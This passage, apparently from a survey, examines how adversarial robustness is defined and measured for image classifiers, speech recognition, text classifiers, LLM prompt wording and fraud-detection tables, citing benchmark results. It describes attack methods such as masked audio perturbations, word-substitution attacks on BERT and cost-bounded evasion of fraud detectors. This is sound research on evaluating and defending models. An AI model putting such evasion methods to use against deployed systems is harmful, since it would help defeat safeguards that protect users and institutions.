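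The other defence of small distances is that they are easy to work with, because an evaluator can reuse the original label. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced this way of scoring as a toy problem and hoped that whatever solved it would also solve harder problems.

Resistance to small changes may be necessary for robustness but far from sufficient. Gilmer and colleagues took the best defended MNIST network of the time, which had withstood every published attack within an L∞ budget of 0.3. They then let an attacker change any pixel more than two pixels from a bright stroke, by any amount. The digits stayed legible, and the attack succeeded every time. A simpler attack, which drew a straight line across the digit at a random angle, typically needed six tries to succeed.

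### Rotations, patches and learned distances

Rotation is the simplest alternative to a pixel budget. Engstrom and colleagues let the attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its width in each direction, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. Anyone would notice a 30-degree tilt, but the attack doesn't have to be invisible to be valid, because a tilted dog is still a dog. The rotation still needs a limit, since a 6 turned far enough becomes a 9.

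This permitted set has only three parameters (an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift), so an attacker can try all 775 combinations on a 5 × 5 × 31 grid and keep the worst. That search cut the accuracy of standard networks from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Even a random rotation and shift could lower accuracy by up to 30%.

Permitting rotations instead of small pixel changes also changed which attack was strongest. Within pixel budgets, the best attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the model's loss fastest. For rotations, Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss has many peaks and that gradient attacks often stop at a low one, so evaluating a model with these attacks would overestimate its robustness. Their best ImageNet network was trained on the worst of ten random transformations and classified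 each input by majority vote over several transformed copies. It kept 56% accuracy under the grid attack, compared with 34% for a standard network trained with extra random rotations and shifts.

Colour changes are another permitted set of this kind. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which changing hue and saturation, with brightness held constant, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 below the 10% expected from guessing among its ten classes.

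A patch attack lets the attacker put any content into one small region, so the budget limits the region's area. The attacker can print the patch as a sticker and put it on a real object, which is hardly possible with faint noise spread over a whole photograph. In the table of distances, the 5 × 5 patch covers 2.4% of the picture but has an L2 length 17 times the usual budget. Gilmer and colleagues remark that the best-known stickers for stop signs are far from subtle, and fit the usual rules only if they are described as small in L0. L0 describes a patch only loosely, because an L0 budget that allows the 5 × 5 patch also allows 25 altered pixels scattered across the picture. A patch is valid as long as enough of the object stays in view for people to recognise it.

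Learned perceptual distances are meant to make the third premise hold. Software runs the original and altered pictures through a trained neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are. Pictures that look alike to people tend to produce similar responses, so one budget could cover faint noise, small shifts and changes of colour together. The German institute appliedAI objects that these distances are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. If an attacker finds a picture that looks different to people but has a small learned distance from the original, the evaluator counts an invalid attack as valid. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, which is a reason to expect such errors. The institute also notes that nobody can say whether a given learned distance is a larger or smaller change than 8 steps per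 pixel, so attacks measured in different ways can't be ranked by size.

### How a leaderboard settles the definition

Few researchers argued for any one of the many candidate measures. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences with much the same rules for the attacker, who starts from a random test picture and changes it by at most ε in one of the standard distances.

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, made those rules official. It began with L∞ and L2 because they were the most studied settings, a choice based on convenience rather than on eyesight or security. The leaderboard tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. Three use the network's internal workings, and the fourth uses only its outputs. A network's score is its robust accuracy after all four.

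A network's robustness score depends on the suite of attacks used to test it as well as on the budget. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for four defended ImageNet networks under a single strong attack of 100 steps and under AutoAttack, using the same 1,000 pictures and the same budget. One network scored 46.5% under the single attack and 42.2% under AutoAttack, while the other three scored between 1.6 and 2.5 points lower under AutoAttack.

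A fixed suite of attacks can also miss weaknesses that an adaptive attack would find. RobustBench deals with this partly by restricting which models may enter. For example, it excludes networks with zero gradients because most of the attacks rely on gradients. It also accepts results from outside adaptive attacks and displays the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated for a model.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the leading entries in July 2026. The last column gives the best accuracy of any undefended network on unaltered images.

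| Test set and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The four leading entries on the leaderboard all use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies networks after training. No entry on the leaderboard is newer than 2024.

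Small differences between published scores mean little. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network of Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10, at 73.71%. The paper's own tests used a quarter of the test images and three of the four attacks, and gave scores about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

A score of 100% is not a sensible target either. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, fitted curves to the results, and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They estimate that people would score about the same on the pictures used to attack their network, because some of those pictures are invalid. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

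The last two columns of the table matter for what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the network mislabels one. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network in L∞ mislabels 6.4% of unaltered pictures and the best ordinary network mislabels 0.5%, so the defended network is about thirteen times as vulnerable to this attack. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that increases errors on unaltered inputs should count as making a system less secure unless its designers can show otherwise.

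Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, disagreed in a separate passage. He argued that security depends less on how many errors exist than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models, and that designers should estimate how often an attacker will be present and choose accordingly. One defence of the period was worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers using the specified method. The same calculation for the current L∞ leader on CIFAR-10 gives 7.3%, assuming an ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong. Below that share, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall.

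A high score also doesn't show that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues compared people with robust ImageNet classifiers on 1,008 pictures designed to make pairs of the classifiers disagree. A search program adjusted the input to an image generator until one classifier confidently gave one label, such as "lion", and the other confidently gave another. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0–86.8% of the time. The four classifiers predicted it 48.6–51.3% of the time, about as well as a coin toss.

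That result comes partly from the design. Each picture paired two classifiers that disagreed about it, so whenever a person agreed with one, the other was wrong, and the average across the four had to be about 50%. It is more informative that people didn't consistently side with any of the four. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Evidently, a network can be stable within 4 steps of a natural photograph and still draw its boundaries beyond that range in places where people would not.

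### Noise, blur and weather

Corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C set no limit on distance, and they average over fixed kinds of noise, blur and weather instead of searching for the worst case. The usual error measure is the mean corruption error. For each type of corruption c, an evaluator adds up the network's error rates E at the five levels of severity and divides by the sum for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

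CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's error rates on the same pictures. If a network's five error rates in fog add up to 200 points and AlexNet's add up to 320, the network's corruption error for fog is 62.5%. The mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over the 15 types, as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps corruptions that are hard for every network from dominating the average. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) reports a score of 76.7% for a standard ResNet-50 network and 69.3% for the same design after training on pictures with altered textures.

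This measure falls whenever a network gets better at clean pictures, even if fog adds as many errors as before. A second version, the relative corruption error, counts only the added errors. It subtracts the network's error on clean pictures from each of the network's terms, and does the same for AlexNet.

Most of these test pictures would exceed the usual limits on pixel changes. Salt-and-pepper noise, for example, turns scattered pixels black or white. A dark pixel that turns white changes by up to 255 steps, about 32 times the usual L∞ limit for CIFAR-10. Drenkow and colleagues take this as evidence that the distance limits are arbitrary and too narrow for real conditions.

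They also criticise the average for giving every corruption and every severity the same weight, although snow is rare in Egypt and common elsewhere, and some errors do far more harm than others. A user who knows the local weather could replace the equal weights with real frequencies, but could not then compare the result with published scores.

Because the corruptions are fixed and public, developers can also train on them. Of the 53 studies in the review, 18 used corrupted pictures in training, and in ten of those these appeared to match the test corruptions. Training on one corruption often doesn't help with others, so a good score from such a study is weak evidence that the network can handle weather it wasn't trained on. Drenkow and colleagues recommend keeping all corruptions out of training and development until the final test.

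### Speech and the limits of hearing

A sound recording is also a long list of numbers, so a researcher could limit the change to each number, as with pixels. Early attacks on speech recognition did this. They added quiet noise evenly throughout the recording, but people could still hear it. A limit on each number is therefore the wrong one for sound if the goal is a change that people don't notice.

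Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, replaced it with a limit taken from the study of hearing. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. The masking threshold is the level below which a listener hears nothing extra, and software can calculate it from the original recording:

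1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second each, and measure the strength of every frequency in each window.
2. Find the maskers, which are peaks that are loud enough to hear in a silent room and stronger than anything else close to them in frequency.
3. Work out how much each masker hides at the frequencies around it, and combine these amounts with the threshold of hearing in silence.

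The result is a threshold θₓ(k) for each frequency k in each window of the recording x. The permitted set contains every change whose strength stays below it:

strength of δ at k ≤ θₓ(k), for every k and every window

This budget depends on the reference input, unlike the 8 steps for photographs. It allows a change that is loud in absolute terms if the speech covers it, as a loud vowel can, but almost no change during a pause between words.

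The attack first finds a small change that makes the system transcribe a sentence the attacker chose. It then removes the limit on size and minimises a quantity that includes a penalty for any part of the change above the threshold. The penalty discourages audible noise but doesn't rule it out, so only listeners could confirm that the attack was valid.

Qin and colleagues altered 1,000 audiobook clips to attack Lingvo, which was then one of the best speech recognition systems. Lingvo transcribed every altered clip as exactly the sentence the attacker had chosen. With the unaltered clips, it got the whole sentence right only 58.6% of the time.

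They then recruited 80 people online and removed three who failed simple checks. Each person did one of three listening tests, with headphones and as many replays as they liked. "Older attack" means the earlier method with a plain limit on size.

| Question to the listener | Unaltered clips | Masked attack | Older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (share answering yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
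| Which of two clips is more natural? (share choosing the unaltered clip over the attack) | – | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two clips identical? (share answering yes; one clip is unaltered) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

For the first question, the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. However, when people could compare both versions, they picked the unaltered clip 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Whether the change counts as unnoticeable therefore depends on the question. Qin and colleagues consider the first question the most realistic, because the victim of an attack hears one clip and has no original to compare it with. The rule for images, that a person sees no difference between x and x′, corresponds to the third question, which is much stricter.

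All these clips went straight into the system as files. When Qin and colleagues simulated loudspeaker playback by adding the echoes of randomly generated rooms, the masked attack failed every time. A version built to survive echoes succeeded in about 63% of cases, but every listener heard noise in it. Moving its changes closer to the masking threshold reduced success to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise, compared with 6% for unaltered clips in the same test. They did not get the attack to work fully through a real loudspeaker and microphone. They cite an attack by Yakura and Sakuma that did work this way, but only for phrases of two or three words and often with much louder changes.

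Similarly, Qin and colleagues cite earlier results in which an attack on images needed more than 16 times as much distortion to work in the physical world. Gilmer and colleagues use a voice assistant as an example of a system whose attacker must sound innocent. In that case, the sound has to cross a room and reach a device that doesn't answer aloud. Somebody also has to be present to be deceived, because otherwise the attacker could simply speak the command.

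## Text: keeping the meaning when words are changed

Written text can't change in ways that nobody notices, as a photograph or a recording can, because it consists of separate characters, and anyone who compares two versions can see which ones differ. Words also don't change by degrees. A pixel can become one step brighter, but there is no next word after "good" on the way to "bad".

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Changing one letter turns "the film is now worth seeing" into "the film is not worth seeing". *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) compares "the movie was good" with "an enjoyable thriller", which share no words but should get the same label from a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The third premise behind the image definition, that people can't see a difference below some numerical distance, therefore has no counterpart in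 text. Researchers instead require that the change keep the meaning, and they disagree mostly about how to check that.

### Word vectors, real words and linguistic rules

A neural network turns each word into a word vector, a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts usually get similar vectors. This makes it possible to copy the image definition, by limiting how far the vectors may move. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska distinguish that definition from two others:

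- **Continuous robustness.** The model f gives the same answer, f(x′) = f(x), for every x′ within distance ε of x, where x is the text as a list of word vectors. The permitted set is a ball around x, and almost none of the points in it correspond to words.
- **Discrete robustness.** The condition is the same, but x′ must consist of the vectors of real words.
- **Semantic robustness.** A linguistic rule R turns a text into a set of new texts. The model's average performance p′ on the new texts must be at least p − τ, where p is its performance on the task and τ is the tolerance.

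One such rule is negation, which turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "a bad film". The correct answer changes from positive to negative, so a robust model has to change its answer too. The first two definitions use the prediction-change criterion. The third uses the new label and takes an average, so a model can get some of the negated sentences wrong and still count as robust.

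Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, because the real words in the ball are among its points. Discrete robustness doesn't imply continuous robustness, because a model may be right about every real word in the ball and change its answer only at a point between them that no text can produce. Semantic robustness includes discrete robustness as a special case, in which the rule replaces words with their neighbours in the ball. It doesn't include continuous robustness, because a rule can only produce words.

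The discrete and semantic definitions can conflict for a rule such as negation. Opposites occur in similar contexts, so "good" and "bad" may have neighbouring vectors. A model that is robust throughout a ball containing both vectors must give the same output for both words. The certified digit classifier made the same error when it kept labelling some pictures of a 5 as "3".

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested whether networks trained for the first kind of robustness also had the third. They trained small networks of two designs on film reviews. They trained some in the ordinary way and others with interval bounds, to resist changes of up to 0.001 or 0.01 in each number of a word vector. They then tested the networks on sentences built from templates, such as a review that praises the actors and condemns the film. The table gives average accuracy, and guessing would score 50%.

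| Test sentences | Fully connected: ordinary | Trained for 0.001 | Trained for 0.01 | Convolutional: ordinary | Trained for 0.001 | Trained for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 40.3% | 38.5% | 42.5% | 37.5% | 49.5% | 47.2% |
| Mixed sentiment | 47.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% | 47.6% | 54.0% | 44.9% |
| Sarcasm | 51.4% | 43.3% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 63.5% | 16.5% |

Robust training did not consistently help. It made the convolutional networks better at handling negation, made the fully connected networks much worse at mixed sentiment, and had erratic effects on sarcasm, where networks of the same kind differed by tens of points.

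A cautious reader might not conclude much more from these figures, because the ordinary networks had not learned to handle negation, even though they scored about 90% on normal reviews.

The budgets were also tiny. The word vectors spread over a region about 3.17 across, so changing each number in a vector by 0.01 may not reach any other word. The result shows that this kind of training doesn't teach a network about negation, but the two kinds of robustness may still be compatible. BERT, a larger network pretrained on a lot of general text, scored 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and over 84% on sarcasm without any robust training, although its accuracy on normal reviews was also about 90%.

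### Certifying sixty million sentences

The permitted set can also be a list of words for each position, with no distance at all. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, define it this way:

B(x) = { x̃ : x̃ᵢ is in S(x, i) for every i }

S(x, i) is the list of words allowed in position i, including the original word, and the attacker picks one word from each list. A ten-word sentence with five substitutes for each word has six choices per position, so the permitted set contains 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 sentences. The IMDB film reviews that Jia and colleagues used had a median of 10³¹ permitted versions per review, about as many as 40 words with five substitutes each would give. The largest number for a single review was 10²⁷¹.

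Each list held up to eight of the word's nearest neighbours in word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to keep words with opposite meanings apart. Jia and colleagues then used a language model to remove substitutes that made the sentence too improbable. They made the lists once, from the original text. An earlier attack had recalculated them after every swap, so one word could change several times and drift away from its original meaning.

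Such drift can be large. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, those words to their own neighbours, and so on, 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words ended up in a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A designer therefore can't get robustness simply by making the model treat all neighbouring words as the same word.

Interval bounds can cover every combination of permitted words without listing them all. For each position, a program looks up the vectors of the permitted words and records the lowest and highest value in each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains all of those vectors, and the proof then works as it does for images.

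Suppose one position in a sentence allows three words, with the invented vectors (0.8, 0.3) for "good", (0.6, 0.5) for "nice" and (0.5, 0.2) for "fine". The network's score is twice the first number minus the second, which gives 1.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The smallest box containing all three vectors runs from 0.5 to 0.8 in the first number and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second, so the lowest score in the box is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the network outputs "positive" for scores above 0.4, this one calculation certifies all three words. If the threshold is 0.6, all three words still score above it, but the proof fails because the box also includes the corner (0.5, 0.5), which scores only 0.5 and does not correspond to any of the words. A ten-word sentence needs ten boxes and one pass through the network, however many sentences the boxes represent.

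Jia and colleagues trained their networks to keep these bounds tight, partly by adjusting the word vectors so that the boxes fitted more closely. On 1,000 reviews, their best network kept 75.0% accuracy under attack and had certificates for 74.2%, so its true robust accuracy on those reviews lies between these two figures. An ordinary network of the same design kept 7.9% and had certificates for 0.1%. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

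Certification with interval bounds works less well for larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds widen so quickly with depth that they are useless for BERT, and it certifies 76.45% of IMDB reviews by another method. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) reports that certificates from interval bounds don't apply to models that read characters or parts of words, and it describes alternatives that don't depend on a model's structure. A certificate for word substitutions also doesn't cover an inserted "not", a deleted word or a full paraphrase.

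### Four constraints on a valid attack

A list of neighbouring words only approximates the requirement to keep the meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that attacks with similar aims applied this requirement differently, and they sorted the requirements into four constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires | An edit that breaks it |
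|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text still means the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammar | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Edit distance | Few characters change | "a 5umm3r's day", with similar damage to other words |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect an alteration | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

The constraints depend on the attacker. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Someone who shares an illegal copy of a document doesn't need to avoid suspicion. A change that keeps the meaning can still change the correct label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" can change the label if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

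Morris and colleagues then checked two well-known attacks that swap words for synonyms, TextFooler and a genetic algorithm that breeds successive generations of altered texts. People rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below Morris and colleagues' minimum of 4. In one example, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

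To enforce the constraints, they added a grammar checker to TextFooler and raised the required similarity between swapped words and between whole sentences until people agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. They ran both versions against BERT on five datasets:

| Dataset | Attack success, original rules | Attack success, strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
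| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task, more varied text) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity mattered most. Without it, the attack success rate rose again to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it by less than two percentage points. The low success rates don't prove that BERT is robust to every valid substitution, because strict limits also reject some good paraphrases, and a better search might find more attacks within those limits.

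The constraints also changed which attack had the higher success rate. TextFooler's designers had reported a higher rate than the genetic attack's, but they had used looser limits. Under equal limits, the genetic attack succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6% on Rotten Tomatoes under the strict rules), though it needed over 160 times as many queries to the model.

### A second model to check the meaning

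Software that searches through thousands of candidate sentences produces too many for people to check, so it uses a second model to score how similar each one is to the original. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, points out that this second model can also be wrong. When an attack succeeds, either the attacked model has made a mistake or the second model has given a high score to a sentence whose meaning changed.

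In his example, a model correctly decides that "Two men are sitting down" follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". The attack changes the conclusion to "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly answers that the sentences now contradict each other. But the checker gives the original and changed conclusions a similarity of 0.93 out of 1. With a threshold of 0.9, the evaluator would record a successful attack even though the model answered correctly both times.

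To see how often this can happen, Morris attacked the checkers directly. He replaced at least three words with their opposites and looked for results that the checkers still scored as similar. He found some, but at any given threshold he found ordinary adversarial examples more than twice as often. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, separated valid from invalid changes better than BERTScore, another checker, in all nine comparisons.

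A stricter threshold reduces these errors but does not remove the circularity. As with distances between images, a perfect checker would be at least as hard to build as many of the models being tested.

### What readers make of attacked text

Using human judges avoids this circularity, at some expense. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to read short reviews and judge whether each was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it. The altered reviews came from nine attacks that change words.

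| | Attacked reviews | Unaltered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Readers gave the original label | 71.86% | 88.78% |
| Readers suspected an alteration | 60.33% | 21.43% |

Readers disagreed with the original label of 28.14% of the reviews altered by the attacks, but they also disagreed with the label of 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points. Similarly, 60.33% suspected an alteration in the altered reviews, compared with 21.43% in the unaltered ones.

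Results also varied widely around the average. For two attacks, BAE and CLARE, readers gave the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing. For four others, the figure was between 84.2% and 87.5%, not significantly different from that for unaltered text. One of these four was Jia and colleagues' version of the genetic attack, so the result supports their assumption that their substitutions usually keep the label.

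TextFooler was another of the four, at 85.9%, although the raters in the study by Morris and colleagues doubted that it kept the meaning. Both findings can be right. Replacing "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike" changes the meaning, but a reader may still be able to tell whether the critic liked the film. Keeping the label may be enough for a sentiment classifier, whereas a translation system has to preserve much more.

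Dyrmishi and colleagues found no relation between the number of altered words and whether readers gave the original label. But readers found reviews with more altered words less clear and more suspicious. Limiting the number of altered words therefore limits how odd a text looks but doesn't ensure that its label stays the same. These results cover only English reviews of up to 50 words. The researchers also chose texts to spread the number of alterations evenly, so the averages don't describe what each attack would typically produce.

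Human checks can also produce misleading totals. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is a test set built by attacking five standard language tasks. An altered example from the automatic attacks was kept only if at least four of five annotators agreed on a label and that label matched the original. The paper reports that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Its own breakdown doesn't support this, because software had already removed 60–80% of the examples before annotators saw them, mostly because they failed to fool other models or changed too many words. Of the rest, 30–40% failed because annotators disagreed and 20–30% because the label had changed. In total, people rejected roughly half to two-thirds of the examples they saw.

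Because of the filtering, a score on this test set measures how well old attacks work on a new model. Wang and colleagues kept the automatically generated examples because they fooled several models related to BERT, and nobody had designed them for the model under test. The best model averaged 60.86%, compared with 92.67% on the unaltered tasks, but an attack aimed at that model could lower its score further.

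### Typing errors and prompt wording

A language model that answers set questions faces the same problem without an attacker, since people make typing errors and ask the same thing in different ways. Requests for harmful answers and instructions hidden in a text need a different definition of robustness. For question answering, the permitted changes usually include every rewording that leaves the correct answer the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) also requires the rewording to keep all the information needed for the answer. A model and human experts checked samples, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and helped to judge them, so the check is still partly circular.

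They tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading commercial models of 2025, along with several open models. The table shows a selection. Each figure shows how many percentage points a model lost under the most harmful change of its kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typing errors and other word-level changes | Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | Added context, such as an emotional phrase | Paraphrase |
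|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing changed the most words but usually did the least harm. Romanou and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model wrote the paraphrases in standard phrasing that other models process easily. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step raised its accuracy, but its average loss under three word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

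In Brittlebench, a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on about 265,000 paraphrased questions and found that scores fell significantly while rankings stayed fairly stable. The two results are compatible because the 34 models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and a loss of a few points seldom reverses such wide gaps. The six models in Brittlebench were closer together, and the changes that disturbed their ranking most involved quotation marks and line breaks, which Lunardi and colleagues did not test.

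Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions with 12 versions of the instructions. Under a common automatic method, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation was half a point. Human annotators largely agreed with that judge. Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording is mostly an artefact of evaluation. They varied only the instructions, not the questions, so their result doesn't explain the losses from typing errors in Brittlebench.

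A stable average can also hide unstable answers. Imagine two models that each score 50%. One answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the other half in none. The other answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. Romanou and colleagues separate the two cases by splitting the variance of the results:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

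Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first model's variance is all between questions, and the second's is all within them. If robustness means answering a question correctly in every wording, the first model scores 50% and the second scores zero. In Brittlebench, variance within questions was roughly half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Those shares are upper limits because each test ran only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

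Hua and colleagues' human annotations of 50 of the science questions show the same pattern. Gemma-2 answered seven of these correctly under some instructions and incorrectly under others, although its overall accuracy barely changed. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that a single wording was rarely the best or worst for all examples. On average, 54% of the variability in results for individual examples came from how particular wordings combined with particular examples.

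*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, found that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable when their style changed. This may be partly because a prompt that nearly always works has little room to vary. In Sadrieh's training experiments, showing models many wordings of each task gave the highest average accuracy. Another method, which resolved conflicts between the changes that different wordings would make to the model, nearly halved the variance on individual examples in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy. The best training method therefore depends on whether robustness means a high average over wordings or the same result for each question.

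## Tables and programs: what an attacker can do and afford

A payment record is one row of a table, with an amount, a device, an email address and a type of card. A reader can judge whether a reworded question still means the same thing, but a payment record gives them much less to judge, and a bank's software usually approves or blocks the payment before anyone sees it. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that robustness has a different meaning for this kind of data.

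Robustness is defined differently for tables partly because their columns hold different kinds of data. Every number in a photograph records the brightness of one colour at one point, so a single limit on the size of a change can apply to all of them. A table may hold salary, age and marital status in separate columns, and nobody can say whether a $1,000 change in salary is bigger than a change from married to divorced.

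It is also unclear what an unnoticeable change would be. Kireev and colleagues imagine a fraudulent payment of $200 from an Android phone. Changing the amount to $201 might count as imperceptible, but any exact limit would be arbitrary, and the question hardly makes sense for a switch from Android to an iPhone. The thief doesn't need the change to be unnoticeable anyway. A change from $200 to $2,000 is obvious to anyone who compares the two records, but the attack still succeeds if the detector lets the payment through.

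Attacks on tables also differ in their value to the attacker. Image benchmarks count every misclassified picture equally, but a thief gains ten times as much from a $2,000 fraudulent payment that goes undetected as from a $200 one.

### Budgets and profits

Kireev and colleagues replace distance with cost. Let x be the original record, y its correct label, f the classifier and A(x) the set of records that the attacker is able to produce from x. The cost c(x, x′) is what the attacker spends on turning x into x′. A cost-bounded attacker with a budget ε looks for a record x′ that meets three conditions:

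x′ in A(x), f(x′) ≠ y, c(x, x′) ≤ ε

A cost can apply to changes in categories as well as numbers. It can depend on direction, so that raising an income costs more than lowering it. It can also add up over the columns, whereas many studies of tree ensembles limit each column separately, with no limit on the total. The first formal studies of evasion, in 2005 and 2006, predate attacks on image networks and described attackers who minimise their costs. Researchers largely switched to distances once images became the standard test.

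A fixed budget still treats all attacks as equally worthwhile. Kireev and colleagues therefore add a gain g(x′), which is what the attacker receives if x′ gets through. The attacker's utility, or profit, is the gain minus the cost. A utility-bounded attacker goes ahead only if the profit reaches a margin τ:

x′ in A(x), f(x′) ≠ y, g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

Suppose a detector blocks three fraudulent payments but would let each of them through from a different device, and changing the device costs $50.

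| Payment | Cost | Profit | Allowed by a $30 cost budget? | Allowed if the thief must at least break even? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $50 | −$30 | No | No |
| $200 | $50 | $150 | No | Yes |
| $2,000 | $50 | $1,950 | No | Yes |

With a $30 budget, an evaluator would report that the detector is robust for all three payments, although a thief could make $2,100 from two of them. Raising the budget to $50 or more would allow all three attacks, including the one on which the thief loses $30. If the attacker can't change the gain, the profit test amounts to a separate budget for each record, ε(x) = g(x) − τ. With a margin τ of zero, the budgets here are $20, $200 and $2,000.

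### When the correct label changes too

Neither definition requires x′ to keep the true class of x. Kireev and colleagues consider that requirement counterproductive for tables. If attackers can afford a change and it gets them what they want, the change is a real threat, whatever the new record's correct label.

Ignoring the true class makes little difference for fraud, where altering the record doesn't change the correct label. It matters more for loans, because an applicant who moves to a better-paid job may really become able to repay. A model that then approves the loan is right under the new-label criterion, but the same approval counts as a failure under the cost-bounded definition if the cost of the move was within the bound. Research on strategic classification, which studies people who adapt to a decision rule, doesn't treat them as adversaries. Ignoring the true class is therefore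 safest where the changes people can make to their records only disguise the facts.

### Three datasets with prices

Kireev and colleagues tested their definitions on three public datasets.

| | TwitterBot | IEEECIS | HomeCredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | About 3,400 Twitter accounts | About 600,000 financial transactions | About 300,000 loan applications |
| Task | Detect bots | Detect fraud | Predict default |
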